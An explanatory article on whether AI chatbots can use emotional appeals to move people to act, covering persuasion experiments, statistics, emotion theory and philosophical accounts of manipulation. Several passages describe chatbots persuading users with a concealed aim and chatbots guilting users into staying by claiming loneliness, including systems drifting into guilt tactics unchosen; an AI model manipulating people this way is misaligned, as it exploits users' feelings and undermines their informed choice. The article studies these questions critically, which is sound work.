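# Emotionally persuasive AI: whether it can move people to act at scale, and how emotional appeals differ from rational persuasion

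## Persuasion, action and how experiments measure them

Emotionally persuasive AI is artificial intelligence that influences people by arousing feelings such as fear, guilt, anger or empathy. Most of these systems are chatbots, programs that hold a conversation in writing or speech, though the same technology also writes advertisements and fundraising letters. Preachers, politicians and advertisers have long appealed to feeling, and people often claim that emotion influences behaviour more strongly than anything else. If they are right, a program that could appeal to emotion in millions of conversations at once would matter a good deal to charities and health campaigns as well as to swindlers.

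Whether AI can use emotional appeals to move people to act depends on three questions that are often conflated. Does an emotional appeal move people more than a reasoned argument, one whose evidence the listener can examine and reject? Can an AI system make such appeals well? And does an effect that appears in an experiment survive outside it, where nobody pays people to listen? Answering yes to one doesn't answer the others. Emotional appeals might be powerful but chatbots might make them badly, or chatbots might move people without appealing to emotion. Either kind of appeal could also succeed in a paid study and then find no audience outside it.

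Persuasion experiments can measure attitudes or behaviour. An attitude outcome is a change in what people say they believe or support, such as a higher rating for a policy. A behavioural outcome is something people do, such as signing a petition or donating money. A message can change one without changing the other.

### From message to act

A message reaches a person, holds their attention, changes a feeling or a belief, and may then lead to an act. The psychologist William McGuire divided this process into twelve steps, listed in The Communication Initiative's *Information-Processing Paradigm*. A person must encounter the message, pay attention to it, become interested, understand it, learn any skill it teaches, accept its position, remember it, recall it when it is relevant, make a decision based on it, act, find the act rewarding, and make the new position habitual. In McGuire's scheme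 each step depends on all the earlier ones, so weakness at a single step is enough to make a campaign fail.

Exposure, the number of people who meet a message and attend to it, matters as much in principle as the message's effect on each of them, a point Tappin (2025) makes at length in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*. A charity's appeal for signatures on a petition against keeping breeding pigs in narrow cages, for example, may never reach the people it could have moved. This is a greater problem for chatbots than for posters, because somebody has to start the conversation and the subject has to come up in it. In the field experiment behind *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), chatbots were told to argue for or against a universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone, but they could do so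 only when the conversation gave them a natural opening. Recruitment matters as well. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) sought participants both on a paid survey panel and through advertisements on Meta's platforms. Panel members have already agreed to take part, whereas people who see an advertisement can ignore it.

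An appeal that reaches someone must also hold their attention, since a reader can scroll on and a chatbot user can close the window after one reply. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, consider the difficulty of holding attention perhaps the most important obstacle to AI persuasion in the real world. Their participants were online workers paid to take part, and it is unclear how many people would voluntarily keep up a demanding political discussion with a chatbot.

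People can pay attention to an appeal without agreeing with it. They may read all of it and miss its point, or understand it and find its demand too extreme. An appeal can also change someone's feelings without changing their beliefs, or the reverse. One reader may pity caged pigs and still think the farmer has no choice, while another may accept every fact about the cages and feel nothing.

A reader may agree with an appeal and intend to sign, but never do it. Psychologists call this the intention–behaviour gap. *Understanding the intention-behavior gap* reports that intentions rarely if ever account for all the variation in what people do. Researchers can overlook this gap too. In *Expressing intentions is not climate action*, Dablander, Lange and colleagues (2025) criticised an online study of nearly 8,000 people whose title referred to motivating action on climate change, although the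 study had recorded only what participants said they intended to do.

McGuire's chain is too strict in requiring attitudes to change before behaviour does. Someone who has opposed the cages for years doesn't need to change their mind before signing the petition; a reminder and a link may be enough. Political campaigners therefore treat conversion (changing the minds of people who disagree) and mobilisation (getting people who already agree to act) as different jobs.

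### Conversation with a language model

The chatbots in these studies run on language models, which are AI systems that learn to write text by predicting the next word across an enormous amount of existing text. A language model consists of many layers of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. When the model predicts wrongly during training, an algorithm adjusts those strengths slightly to reduce the error, and it repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, developers then refine the model in a second stage, for instance by having people judge its answers and rewarding the kind they prefer. The finished model goes into a product such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

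Whoever runs a chatbot can give the model standing instructions that the user does not see. Persuasion experiments rely on such instructions. Researchers tell the model to "persuade this person to sign", for example, with or without advice on how, and the model writes its own messages. By changing only the advice, researchers can compare an emotional approach with a factual one using the same model and the same cause.

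A static advertisement can address only the objections its designer foresaw, so the charity's poster may not address a reader's worry that better housing for pigs would make pork too expensive. A language model can answer that objection and the next one, and can change its tone or argument when the first one fails. It also doesn't get tired, as a canvasser does after an evening of knocking on doors. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but someone who uses it to persuade people pays very little for each additional conversation. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, getting content in front of people often costs more than generating it.

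Most of these advantages help in the middle of the chain, by holding attention and answering doubts, but do little to bring anyone into the conversation. People can take in a poster at a glance, while talking with a chatbot takes several minutes and some typing. To see what conversation adds, Hackenburg and colleagues had some participants read a 200-word persuasive message written by a model and others talk with a model about the issue.

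### How a randomised experiment works

To know whether a conversation changed what people did, researchers would have to know what the same people would have done without it. Nobody can observe that, so they randomly assign participants to a treatment group, which has the persuasive conversation, or a control group, which has no conversation or a neutral one. Random assignment should make the groups alike on average in age, politics, generosity and everything else, including traits nobody thought to ask about. If the groups differ afterwards by more than chance would produce, the conversation caused the difference.

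*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports petition experiments that used this design. Participants in the United Kingdom first rated their support for a real petition, and for the organisation behind it, on a scale from 1 to 7. Most then had a conversation of two to ten turns with a language model instructed to get them to sign without revealing that aim. The control group talked with the same kind of model about fluoride, recycling, antibiotics or artificial sweeteners. This control removes any effect of merely chatting with a machine, which having the control group simply wait would not have done. All participants then rated the petition again. Those who said they were willing to sign could go to a separate page, and they counted as having signed only if they entered their name and email address there, agreed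 to receive updates and pressed the button. The researchers explained the purpose of the study at the end.

Experiments need a control group even when they record each person's opinion at the start, because ratings can change for reasons other than the persuasive message. People may answer differently the second time they see a question, guess what the researcher hopes to find, or hear something on the news if the study lasts for weeks. Comparing the two groups removes whatever change they share. The first rating lets the analyst adjust for existing differences of opinion, which makes the estimate more precise. It also shows whether the people whose ratings changed were opponents or existing supporters.

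Some studies add a group that talks with a human persuader, which lets researchers test separately whether the chatbot is more persuasive than a person. A chatbot could be less persuasive than the person and still have a large effect compared with the control group.

Random assignment keeps the treatment and control groups comparable only if people stay in the experiment. If the persuasive chatbot annoys sceptics so much that they leave before the final question, those who remain in the treatment group will look more favourable than the control group, even if the chatbot changed nobody's mind. One check, which Hackenburg and colleagues used, is to fill in each missing final rating with that person's first rating, as though the conversation had no effect, and see whether the conclusions hold.

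Researchers can also choose how to analyse their data. They could count everyone who said they were willing to sign, or only those who finished. They could leave out participants who typed one-word replies, or look only at young people. If they try enough of these variants, they will find one that shows an effect by chance. The usual safeguard is preregistration. As Bakker, Veldkamp and colleagues (2020) describe it in *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations*, researchers specify the design and analysis in advance, post the plan in a public repository before they see the outcomes, and report every analysis they planned. The plan has to be detailed to be useful. A plan to exclude "outliers", for example, doesn't restrict researchers unless it defines an outlier and specifies how they will treat one. Researchers may still explore their data for unexpected results if they label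 that work as exploratory. Hackenburg and colleagues did this in their first petition experiment, where they explored how effects on attitudes related to effects on behaviour, and then preregistered the same analysis for the second.

### What the numbers mean

In a hypothetical experiment with 100 people in each group, 20 people in the control group sign a petition, and 40 sign in the group that has a persuasive conversation. The effect is the difference between the two percentages, or +20 percentage points (pp). It can also be described as an increase of 100 per cent. Both descriptions are correct, but the second can make a small effect sound large. A rise from 1 signature in 100 to 2 is also an increase of 100 per cent, but an effect of only 1 pp.

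The 20 pp effect is a net figure. About 20 of the 40 signers in the treatment group would presumably have signed anyway, and the data don't show which ones. The chatbot may also have discouraged a few people from signing, in which case it persuaded more than 20 others to sign.

With only 100 people in each group, part of the difference could be due to chance. A 95% confidence interval indicates how much. It is calculated from the standard error, which measures how much the estimate would typically vary from one such experiment to the next. In this example the standard error is the square root of (0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 100) + (0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 100), or about 0.063 (6.3 pp). The interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from roughly +8 to +32 pp. With 1,000 people in each group and the same percentages, it would narrow to between +16 and +24 pp.

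Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that if researchers repeatedly computed 95% confidence intervals in valid studies, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. The 95% describes the method, so it is not the chance that the true effect lies within the first interval, between 8 and 32. Any single interval shows which effect sizes fit the data better than others, assuming everything else about the study is sound. It does not account for sceptics who left the study, or for participants who differ from the general public.

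Effects on attitudes are calculated differently. Many studies ask people to rate their agreement on a scale from 0 to 100 and compare the averages of the two groups. Suppose that agreement with the petition averages 50 in the control group, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 25, and that people sign whenever their agreement is above 71. If the ratings follow a bell-shaped curve, about one person in five signs. For two in five to sign, the average has to rise to about 65, so an effect of +20 pp in signatures corresponds to about +15 points in attitude. Researchers often call these points percentage points too, which can be confusing, because a 15-point rise does not mean that 15 more people in every 100 agree. Everybody might have moved by 15 points, or three people in ten by 50.

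A standardised effect divides the difference by the spread, so that researchers can compare studies that use different scales. Here it is 15 ÷ 25, or 0.6. A shift of 0.9 on a 7-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.5 would give the same figure. By a common convention, 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium, but the figure can mislead because it depends on the spread. If the audience's opinions were closer together, with a standard deviation of 12.5, the same 15-point difference would give an effect of 1.2. Hackenburg and colleagues standardised their attitude ratings by subtracting each person's first rating from the second and dividing by the spread of the first ratings.

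All of this assumes that the conversation worked by raising agreement. It might instead have left average agreement at 50 but made signing easier or more urgent, so that people signed if their agreement was above 56 rather than above 71. About 40 in 100 would sign in this case too. But the attitude effect would be zero, and researchers who recorded only ratings would conclude that the conversation had failed.

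## How an appeal to emotion differs from a reasoned argument

An emotional appeal can make signing a petition feel urgent without changing how much a person agrees with it. A photograph of a sow that cannot turn around in its cage may lead a reader to sign even if it doesn't change what they believe about pig farming. An argument has to act through the reader's beliefs, and it may change those without leading them to sign.

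### From a cue to an impulse

An emotional response begins with a cue, such as the photograph. The reader appraises it, judging what it means for them or for something they care about, usually fast and often without noticing. A feeling follows, with bodily changes such as a quicker heartbeat. The feeling brings what psychologists call action readiness, an inclination towards a particular kind of behaviour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers from Plato to Hume thought of emotions as responses to events that matter to a person, setting off bodily changes and typically motivating characteristic behaviour.

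The appraisal determines which emotion the cue arouses. A reader who looks at the cage and thinks of the diseases that spread on crowded farms may feel fear, which inclines people to avoid things. One who thinks the farmer is doing wrong may feel angry and want to confront somebody. One who remembers eating bacon at breakfast may feel guilty and want to make amends, and one who imagines life as the sow may feel empathy and want to help. Not all of these impulses lead people to sign a petition. The frightened reader could stop buying pork, and the guilty one could close the page to make the feeling go away. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that sadness, unlike rage, doesn't involve a strong motivation to act, so a photograph that only makes people sad may do the charity little good.

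A reasoned argument supports a claim with evidence. For example, a charity might claim that better housing for pigs would hardly raise the price of pork, and cite figures from farms that have already made the change. The reader then asks whether those farms were typical and who collected the figures. If the figures seem reliable, the reader revises a belief and may then intend to sign. Philosophers call this rational persuasion, and it may still leave the reader with no inclination to act.

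So an emotion comes with an impulse to act, whereas an argument has to connect with something the person already wants. David Hume went further and held that reason alone never moves anyone to act. Even if he was right, it doesn't follow that emotion is the strongest influence on behaviour, though people who claim this sometimes have a thought like his in mind. Every act may need a desire or a feeling behind it, but the message need not supply one. A reader who already cares about pigs may lack only a fact, such as how long a sow spends in the cage, and a dry sentence stating it could move them as much as the photograph.

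### How much thinking a message gets

Richard Petty and John Cacioppo proposed the elaboration likelihood model in 1981, which distinguishes two routes to persuasion. On the central route, people think carefully about the merits of the issue, which the model calls "elaboration". On the peripheral route, they are persuaded through low-effort processes, such as liking the speaker. How much people elaborate depends on their motivation, which rises when the issue affects them personally, and on their ability, which falls when something distracts them. Earlier psychologists had explained persuasion by whether a message prompts favourable or unfavourable thoughts. According to Petty and Briñol, in *Psychological Processes Underlying Persuasion*, the model was proposed to account for what this explanation left out, since numerous studies had shown that people also change their minds with hardly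 any thought. Attitudes that people form with a good deal of thought tend to last longer and to have more effect on what they do.

The model's central and peripheral routes differ in how much people think, not in what kind of message they receive. Many readers of the model have mistakenly put arguments on the central route and emotions on the peripheral one. A reader who skims a charity's page of statistics, notices only that there are a lot of them, and concludes that the charity must be competent has been persuaded by the peripheral route. Emotion can also influence people who are thinking hard. In *Emotion and persuasion*, Petty and Briñol (2015) review the evidence and describe five ways emotion can affect persuasion.

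When people think little, a good or bad feeling acts as a simple cue that makes whatever comes with it seem better or worse. In one set of studies that Petty and Briñol describe, researchers briefly paired cartoon characters with pictures that aroused emotion, and people came to prefer the characters paired with pleasant pictures. The feeling can be unrelated to the thing being judged. Petty and Briñol imagine a customer who feels queasy in a bank's disorienting lobby and gives a survey taker a poor opinion of the bank. With more time to reflect, the customer might dismiss the queasiness as irrelevant and remember that the bank pays the best interest in town.

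When people think more, they can treat a feeling as an argument and judge whether it is a good one. In another experiment, researchers put participants in a happy or sad mood and had them judge a happy or sad story. Sad participants rated the sad story higher than happy participants did, presumably because the story was meant to make readers sad. If their mood had acted only as a cue, they would have rated it lower. Fear appeals work similarly. Because fear is unpleasant, simple association should put people off whatever the message recommends. Fear helps only when people work out that the danger is serious and that the recommended act would avert it, so a frightening message about pig farms should fail if it offers no believable remedy.

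Emotion can also bias thinking by bringing to mind thoughts that match the mood. In a 1993 experiment, Petty and colleagues placed an advertisement for a pen inside a television programme that was either humorous or neutral. They had told some participants that they would later choose a brand of pen as a free gift, which gave them a reason to think about the advertisement, and told the others that they would choose a brand of coffee. The humorous programme improved opinions of the pen in both groups. Among people who expected a pen, it apparently did so by making their thoughts about the pen more favourable. Among those who expected coffee, opinions rose without that change in their thoughts. The ratings alone would not have revealed this difference. The experimenters assigned the programme at random but only measured the thoughts, so the evidence that the programme raised opinions is stronger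 than the evidence about how it did so.

An emotion people feel after thinking about a message can change how much they trust their own thoughts. Happiness may make them more confident in what they have just concluded, so if they have decided that the charity is exaggerating, a cheerful ending to the message could make them more resistant to it. Finally, when nothing else has led people to think a lot or a little, emotion affects how much they think, and it can prompt thought as well as replace it.

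A theory in which one variable can play five roles can explain almost any result after the fact. The theory is informative only if researchers fix the amount of thinking in advance and predict which role the emotion will play, as they did in the pen experiment. Petty and Briñol cite a review that found about a dozen studies of this kind, in which emotions were more likely to affect judgements directly when people were thinking little. These studies are decent support for the distinction between cue and argument. But because emotion can play several roles, a higher rating after an emotional message is no evidence that the message stopped people from using their judgement.

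### Emotions that fit the facts

In the *Rhetoric*, a treatise on persuasion from the fourth century BC, Aristotle names three means of persuasion that a speech can supply, which are the speaker's character (*ethos*), the audience's feelings (*pathos*) and the argument itself (*logos*). Early in the work he complains that stirring a juror to anger, envy or pity is like bending a ruler before using it. Later he goes through the emotions one by one and treats them as having grounds. He defines anger as a painful desire for revenge for an apparent and undeserved slight. A speaker who wants to make an audience angry must therefore convince them that somebody slighted them and had no right to, and the audience can ask whether that is true. Aristotle also says that fear makes people deliberate, which nobody does about a hopeless case.

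Interest in emotions as a part of reasoning revived late in the twentieth century. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces the revival to the philosopher Ronald de Sousa and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, who independently stressed the role of emotions in decisions. De Sousa held that an emotion is a pattern of salience, meaning that it makes some facts stand out and so limits what a person takes into account, which inferences they draw and which options they consider. Fear of an approaching tornado, for example, keeps attention on the tornado. Reasoning needs some such filter because nobody could weigh every available fact, but the filter can also fix attention on something that hardly matters.

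The philosopher Robert Noggle used de Sousa's idea in *Manipulative Actions* (1996), one of the first detailed studies of manipulation. Noggle explains that an emotion may rest on a false belief, as Othello's jealousy does. It may also be the wrong emotion for the facts. When Mary has to cancel a picnic, Peter has reason to be disappointed, but Paul, who dislikes Mary, tries to make him angry. Or the emotion may be justified but irrelevant to the decision. Jill has good reason to fear for her job, but Jack brings up the layoffs while they are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays, so that her anxiety will make her give way.

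Accounts differ on how to judge whether an emotion fits. On the usual view, an emotion fits if it represents its object accurately, so fear fits what is dangerous. In *Affective Engagement*, Pål-Wallin rejects this view and argues that whether an emotion fits depends on the cares and commitments of the person feeling it. If so, two readers could know the same facts about the sow and yet different amounts of pity could be fitting for each of them, without either being mistaken. Noggle also concedes that reasonable people disagree about whether a situation calls for anger or only annoyance.

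An emotion is not simply a belief, because the judgement it involves can persist even when a person knows better. People who step onto the glass floor of a tower may be terrified while knowing that it will hold. Similarly, a reader angered by a photograph of a farm might learn that the farm closed years ago and still feel angry. Beliefs can be stubborn too, but a false statistic makes an explicit claim that someone can check. Emotional appeals and reasoned arguments both involve judgements about the world, and they differ in degree, since the judgement in an emotional appeal is often harder to identify and undo.

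### What makes influence manipulative

A message can be fair or unfair whether or not it appeals to emotion. Manipulation is, roughly, influence that works by deceiving people, exploiting their weaknesses or bypassing their judgement, but philosophers disagree on a more exact definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists counterexamples to the view that all influence other than rational persuasion and coercion is manipulation. Graphic pictures of the dangers of texting while driving needn't manipulate drivers, even if they tell them nothing new. Moral appeals often ask people to imagine being on the receiving end of what they propose to do, which isn't necessarily manipulative either. And someone who dresses up for a job interview gives the employer hardly any evidence of how they normally dress, yet few would call that manipulation. Broadening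 "reason" to include feeling removes these counterexamples but leaves open which appeals to feeling are manipulative.

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator deliberately affects someone's decision in a way that person isn't aware of or can't easily become aware of, typically by exploiting a weakness in how they decide. Frightening pictures on cigarette packets aren't manipulative by this definition, because smokers can easily guess why the pictures are there and roughly how they work. The same pictures would be manipulative if the alcohol lobby had secretly bribed officials to print them so that people would drink instead of smoking. In 2012, Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 users for a week, showing some users fewer positive posts and others fewer negative ones, to find out whether this would change the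 emotions the users themselves displayed (Sunstein, *Manipulation*). This is plausibly a real case of manipulation, because people who don't know about such a change can't allow for it.

But a good deal of manipulation seems to happen openly. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, repeats a case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill in which a father tells his daughter all weekend that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes to New York. She may know exactly what he is doing, but she feels guilty anyway and cancels the trip. Susser and colleagues argue that if the target of an open guilt trip could not resist, she was coerced, and if she could, she merely acted on bad reasons. This is not very convincing. The daughter still had acceptable options, so coercion seems the wrong word, and getting someone to act on bad reasons is close to what many people mean by manipulation. Klenk also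 objects to Susser and colleagues' view that manipulation, like deception, exists only where it succeeds. On that view, whether a car salesman who plays on a buyer's pride is a manipulator would depend on how alert the buyer was, although he did the same thing in either case.

In Noggle's 1996 account, manipulation is wrong because of what the manipulator is trying to do. Noggle describes belief, desire and emotion as psychological "levers", each with an ideal setting: beliefs should be true and relevant, desires should follow what the person thinks there is most reason to do, and emotions should suit the situation. Manipulators try to move a lever away from the setting they consider ideal for the other person, just as liars assert what they believe is false. Describing starving children vividly so that a listener gives their suffering its proper weight is therefore not manipulation, even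 though it appeals to emotion. A charity that leaves out how much of each donation goes on salaries and overheads does manipulate, even if its cause is worthy.

Nagging and peer pressure are a problem for this account because they needn't trick anybody. In a 2025 book, Noggle responds that manipulation is influence that works through a mistake, and that giving in to pressure against one's better judgement is one kind of mistake. For chatbots, the account's reliance on intention is a more serious weakness. Noggle accepts that a sincere racist who stirs up racial fear is doing something wrong but isn't manipulating anyone. It is unclear what, if anything, a language model sincerely believes, and if it has no view of what would be ideal for the user, then on this account nothing it writes could be manipulative. The company's intentions may not settle the question either, because the company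 may ask only for more signatures, and the system may start using guilt to get them without anyone having chosen that method.

Klenk's own proposal suits that situation better. He says a manipulator aims at some effect on a person and doesn't care whether the chosen method shows the person any reasons they have to go along. A company would seem to fit this definition if it kept whichever version of its chatbot collected the most signatures and never looked at how. The concept is very wide and covers parents who distract a toddler, but Klenk accepts this because he doesn't think manipulation is always wrong.

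*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by people at Google DeepMind, avoids the question of intention by defining manipulative outputs. An output is manipulative if it is likely to shape what people believe, prefer or do, and if it exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information in ways likely to degrade their decision-making. It can be manipulative even if nobody intended it to be and it fails to persuade. The paper lists mechanisms to look for, including flattery, simulated feeling, fearmongering, guilt, false authority and the selective use of facts, and ranks deception and openly manipulative strategies as riskier than personalisation. It also distinguishes harm in the process of persuasion from harm in the outcome. For example, an honest argument for a nutritious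 meal does no harm as a process, but the outcome may be terrible if the child who eats the meal has an allergy that nobody knew about.

Noggle had already given the best objection to lists of this kind, which is that the same technique can be manipulation in one setting and good counsel in another. A psychologist may use conditioning to help a patient want what the patient thinks is worth wanting, while a swindler may use it to make people want things they don't think are worth wanting. El-Sayed and colleagues can reply that their definition also requires damage to the person's decision-making. But then the damage determines whether something is manipulation, and the list only helps identify where to look for it. They offer no way to measure that damage. They admit that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice, giving the example of a fitness coach who cites sound evidence about exercise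 and shames the client's body in the same session.

### Four cases

The two distinctions cut across each other, which gives four kinds of message.

| | Fair | Manipulative |
|---|---|---|
| **Emotional** | A charity tells the true and moving story of one caged sow | A chatbot tells a user that it will be lonely if the user leaves |
| **Unemotional** | A chatbot gives a fair summary of the evidence on cages, including the costs to farmers | A calm policy brief on cages is full of false statistics |

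The placing in the table follows ordinary judgement. The three accounts mostly agree with it, but for different reasons and with different conditions.

| Does it manipulate? | Hidden influence | Trickery | Process-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| True story of the sow | No, if the charity is open about its aim | No | Probably not |
| Lonely chatbot | Yes, if the user believes it | Depends on whose intention counts | Yes |
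| Fair summary | No, unless someone conceals its purpose | No | No |
| False statistics | Yes, if the reader believes them | Yes, if the writer knows they are false | Yes |

The story of the sow appeals to pity, but readers know why charities tell such stories, and if cages like this one are common, pity draws attention to something relevant. Noggle's verdict would change if the charity knew that its sow was an extreme case and presented it as normal. The story would still be true and just as moving, but readers would feel more alarm about the ordinary farm than the charity itself thinks is warranted. Under the process-based definition, even the honest version is a less certain case. If readers give one animal more weight than figures about thousands, a strict assessor could say that the story exploits a bias, although it may only make vivid what the figures leave abstract.

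Chatbots do produce farewells like the lonely one. El-Sayed and colleagues would readily call the message manipulative, because it simulates a feeling, suggests a relationship and may arouse guilt, and they assume that AI systems have no emotions to report. Some people are less sure of that assumption, but the case against the message doesn't depend on it. Noggle discusses a man who sulks about where to have dinner although it is his companion's turn to choose. His disappointment is real, but he still manipulates her if he is trying to make it count for more than it should. A user who wants to go to bed has no reason to give a chatbot's loneliness much weight, even if it exists. The hidden-influence account has most difficulty with a user who sees what the message is doing, knows that the company profits from longer conversations, and stays because leaving feels unkind. Nothing is hidden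 from this user, so Susser and colleagues would have to say that the chatbot did not manipulate them.

Even fair evidence can fail the hidden-influence test. Susser and colleagues describe friends who know that someone loves martinis and worries about gaining weight, so they post articles about the calories in alcohol where he will see them. He makes a better decision as a result, but on this account his friends have manipulated him, because he didn't know that anyone was steering him. By the same reasoning, the model's concealed aim in the petition experiments by Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues could make a conversation manipulative even if every sentence in it was accurate and balanced. Noggle wouldn't call it manipulation so long as the facts were true and relevant. This disagreement matters in practice because a rule requiring chatbots to disclose their aims would address the concern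 about hidden influence but not the concerns raised in the other accounts.

The calm brief arouses no particular feeling, flatters nobody and has the form of rational persuasion, with claims, support and a conclusion that follows. But the support is false, so careful readers gain nothing by weighing it and may end up more firmly wrong than careless ones. The philosopher Claudia Mills observed that a manipulator uses reasons as tools for moving people, and that a bad reason may work as well as a good one. If a person invents the figures, the brief is objectionable under all three accounts, as long as the reader believes them. If a language model produces them in error, nobody has tried to mislead the reader, and only the process-based definition clearly applies.

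A brief can also mislead without containing a false number. The writer may quote the two studies that favour a ban on cages and leave out the five that don't, or may choose wording that favours one side. Some evidence suggests that patients more readily accept an operation when told that 90% of people survive it than when told that 10% die. A page of accurate percentages doesn't put people on guard, even if they have learned to be wary of tearful appeals, and they would have to know the evidence already to notice what is missing.

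## Whether emotion moves behaviour more than other means

The claim that emotion moves people to act more than anything else does ranks emotion above habit, money, convenience and other people's example, as well as above facts. It is much stronger than the claim that a photograph of a sow would win a charity more signatures than a page of honest figures. Most campaigners would probably choose the photograph, and they may be right about their own petition. Decades of psychological research on human persuaders allow a fair test of the general claim.

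### Where the claim comes from

The strongest version of the claim is that feeling moves people, while reasoning only works out how to get what they want or finds excuses afterwards. Hume called reason the slave of the passions. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt proposed a similar idea as an empirical theory in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001), arguing that people usually reach moral judgements by quick intuition and then look for reasons to justify them. But neither compared ways of changing behaviour. Haidt's theory concerns judgement, and someone may instantly condemn a practice and then do nothing about it. Haidt also accepted that one person's reasons can change another person's intuitions.

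In *The Long and the Short of It* (2013), Les Binet and Peter Field compared advertising campaigns in the databank of the Institute of Practitioners in Advertising, a British trade body, and concluded that emotional campaigns brought large business gains more often than informational ones. The campaigns were entries for the institute's effectiveness awards. Agencies choose what to enter, so failures are probably underrepresented.

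This kind of selection can reverse a comparison. Suppose agencies ran 100 emotional campaigns, of which 10 were huge successes and 90 failed. They also ran 100 factual campaigns, of which 10 were huge successes, 30 were modest successes and 60 failed. If they entered only the successes, all 10 emotional entries would be huge successes, compared with 10 of the 40 factual ones, so emotional campaigns would look four times as likely to be huge successes. Yet across all the campaigns, the factual ones would have had the same chance of a huge success and four times the chance of succeeding at all. The real campaigns were also not assigned at random, so emotional advertising may have gone to brands that were already doing well.

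People who act often feel strongly, which can make emotion seem to move behaviour more than it does. *A Review of Determinants of Behavior and their Efficacy as Targets* (Albarracin, Fayaz-Farkhad and Granados Samayoa, 2024) covers 145 papers reporting meta-analyses, which average the results of many earlier studies. It reports the results as odds ratios. The odds of an act are the number of people who do it divided by the number who don't, so if 20 people in 100 sign a petition, the odds are 20 ÷ 80, or 0.25. An odds ratio of 2 means that the odds double. The average odds ratio linking emotion and behaviour was 4.78, which counts as large, when researchers only measured the two. It was 1.49, which counts as small, when they tried to change behaviour by arousing emotion.

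The two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is wide, and there are good reasons to expect one. People on a protest march are often angry, but both the anger and the marching may come from years of caring about the cause, and marching may make them angrier. A stranger made angry for a minute hasn't spent years caring about the cause. The gap isn't unique to emotion, since the odds ratio for habits also falls, from 12.37 to 2.67.

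### Emotional appeals against factual ones

The most direct test gives some people an emotional appeal and others a factual one for the same cause. Ng, See and Cheung combined 133 such samples from 22 countries, with 29,338 participants, in *The Influence of Affective and Cognitive Appeals on Persuasion Outcomes*. Emotional appeals did better on average, with a standardised effect of 0.105 (95% confidence interval 0.034 to 0.176). If scores follow a bell-shaped curve, a randomly chosen person who saw the emotional appeal would score higher than one who saw the factual appeal about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

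Effects also varied widely around the average. Ng and colleagues calculated a prediction interval, the range in which the true effect of another similar study would probably fall, of −0.655 to 0.865. The spread they estimated implies that the factual appeal would work better in roughly four studies out of ten, so the average alone gives a campaigner little guidance on which appeal to use.

Culture explains a small part of the variation. Ng and colleagues gave each country a score from 0 to 100 for individualism, the degree to which people see themselves as separate from others rather than as members of a group. The emotional advantage was 0.193 in more collectivist societies and −0.033, close to zero, in the most individualist ones, where the researchers had expected factual appeals to work better. They suggest that people in collectivist societies more readily take on feelings that others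 express. But "more collectivist" here means a score of about 54, because so many of the samples came from the United States and other English-speaking countries. Because people can't be randomly assigned to countries, other differences between countries could also explain the result.

This meta-analysis has two larger limitations as evidence of what gets people to act. First, it averages attitudes, intentions and behaviour into a single figure. Ng and colleagues had planned to include only attitudes and intentions, and added studies of behaviour when reviewers recommended it. Second, they left out stories, on the grounds that a story changes beliefs as well as feelings. The meta-analysis would therefore count the photograph of the sow as an emotional appeal but not the story of her life, though charities rely heavily on such stories.

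### Fear, guilt, anger and moral duty

Meta-analyses of single emotions provide more evidence about behaviour, but they usually compare an emotional message with a neutral message or no message. They can show that appeals to guilt work, for example, without showing that they work better than an argument.

Fear appeals have been studied the most. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples with 27,372 people and found an average effect of 0.29 on attitudes, intentions and behaviour taken together. Behaviour alone seems to change less. Albarracin and colleagues, who counted only overt behaviour, cite a figure of 0.14 from a comprehensive meta-analysis of fear experiments. How much of the effect is due to fear is also uncertain, because only 71 of the 248 studies measured whether the message had frightened people.

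Researchers disagree about whether frightening messages need to offer a remedy. A message has response efficacy if it assures people that the recommended act will avert the danger, and self-efficacy if it assures them that they can carry it out. *Threatening communication* included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured behaviour. In the six that qualified, threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high, with an effect size of 0.31. Tannenbaum and colleagues, who reviewed far more studies but used looser criteria, agree that such assurances help but found that frightening messages without them didn't backfire.

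Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, examined the two kinds of assurance separately across 158 comparisons with 19,736 people. Fear appeals had more influence when they said that the recommended act works, as when a tetanus warning adds that vaccination is the best way to prevent it. Telling people they could do it made no difference. Most of these studies measured either intentions or behaviour, and the analysis combined the two. The six studies are few, but they have the right design and measure the right outcome, so campaigners have good reason to offer a remedy. The finding that fear never backfires looks too strong. Albarracin and colleagues report a meta-analysis of condom-promotion programmes in which arguments meant to increase people's sense of risk reduced condom use.

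Guilt has a smaller effect. *When guilt works* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2023) combined 26 studies with 7,512 people and found an average effect of 0.19. This average covers seven kinds of outcome, including guilt itself, which rose by 0.46. The effect was 0.14 on attitudes, 0.29 on intentions and 0.16 on behaviour. If these figures are right, guilt changes what people intend to do more than what they do, which is the intention–behaviour gap again. The effect also seems to fade. It averaged 0.21 when researchers measured outcomes immediately and 0.13 within a week, and the one study that waited longer found no effect.

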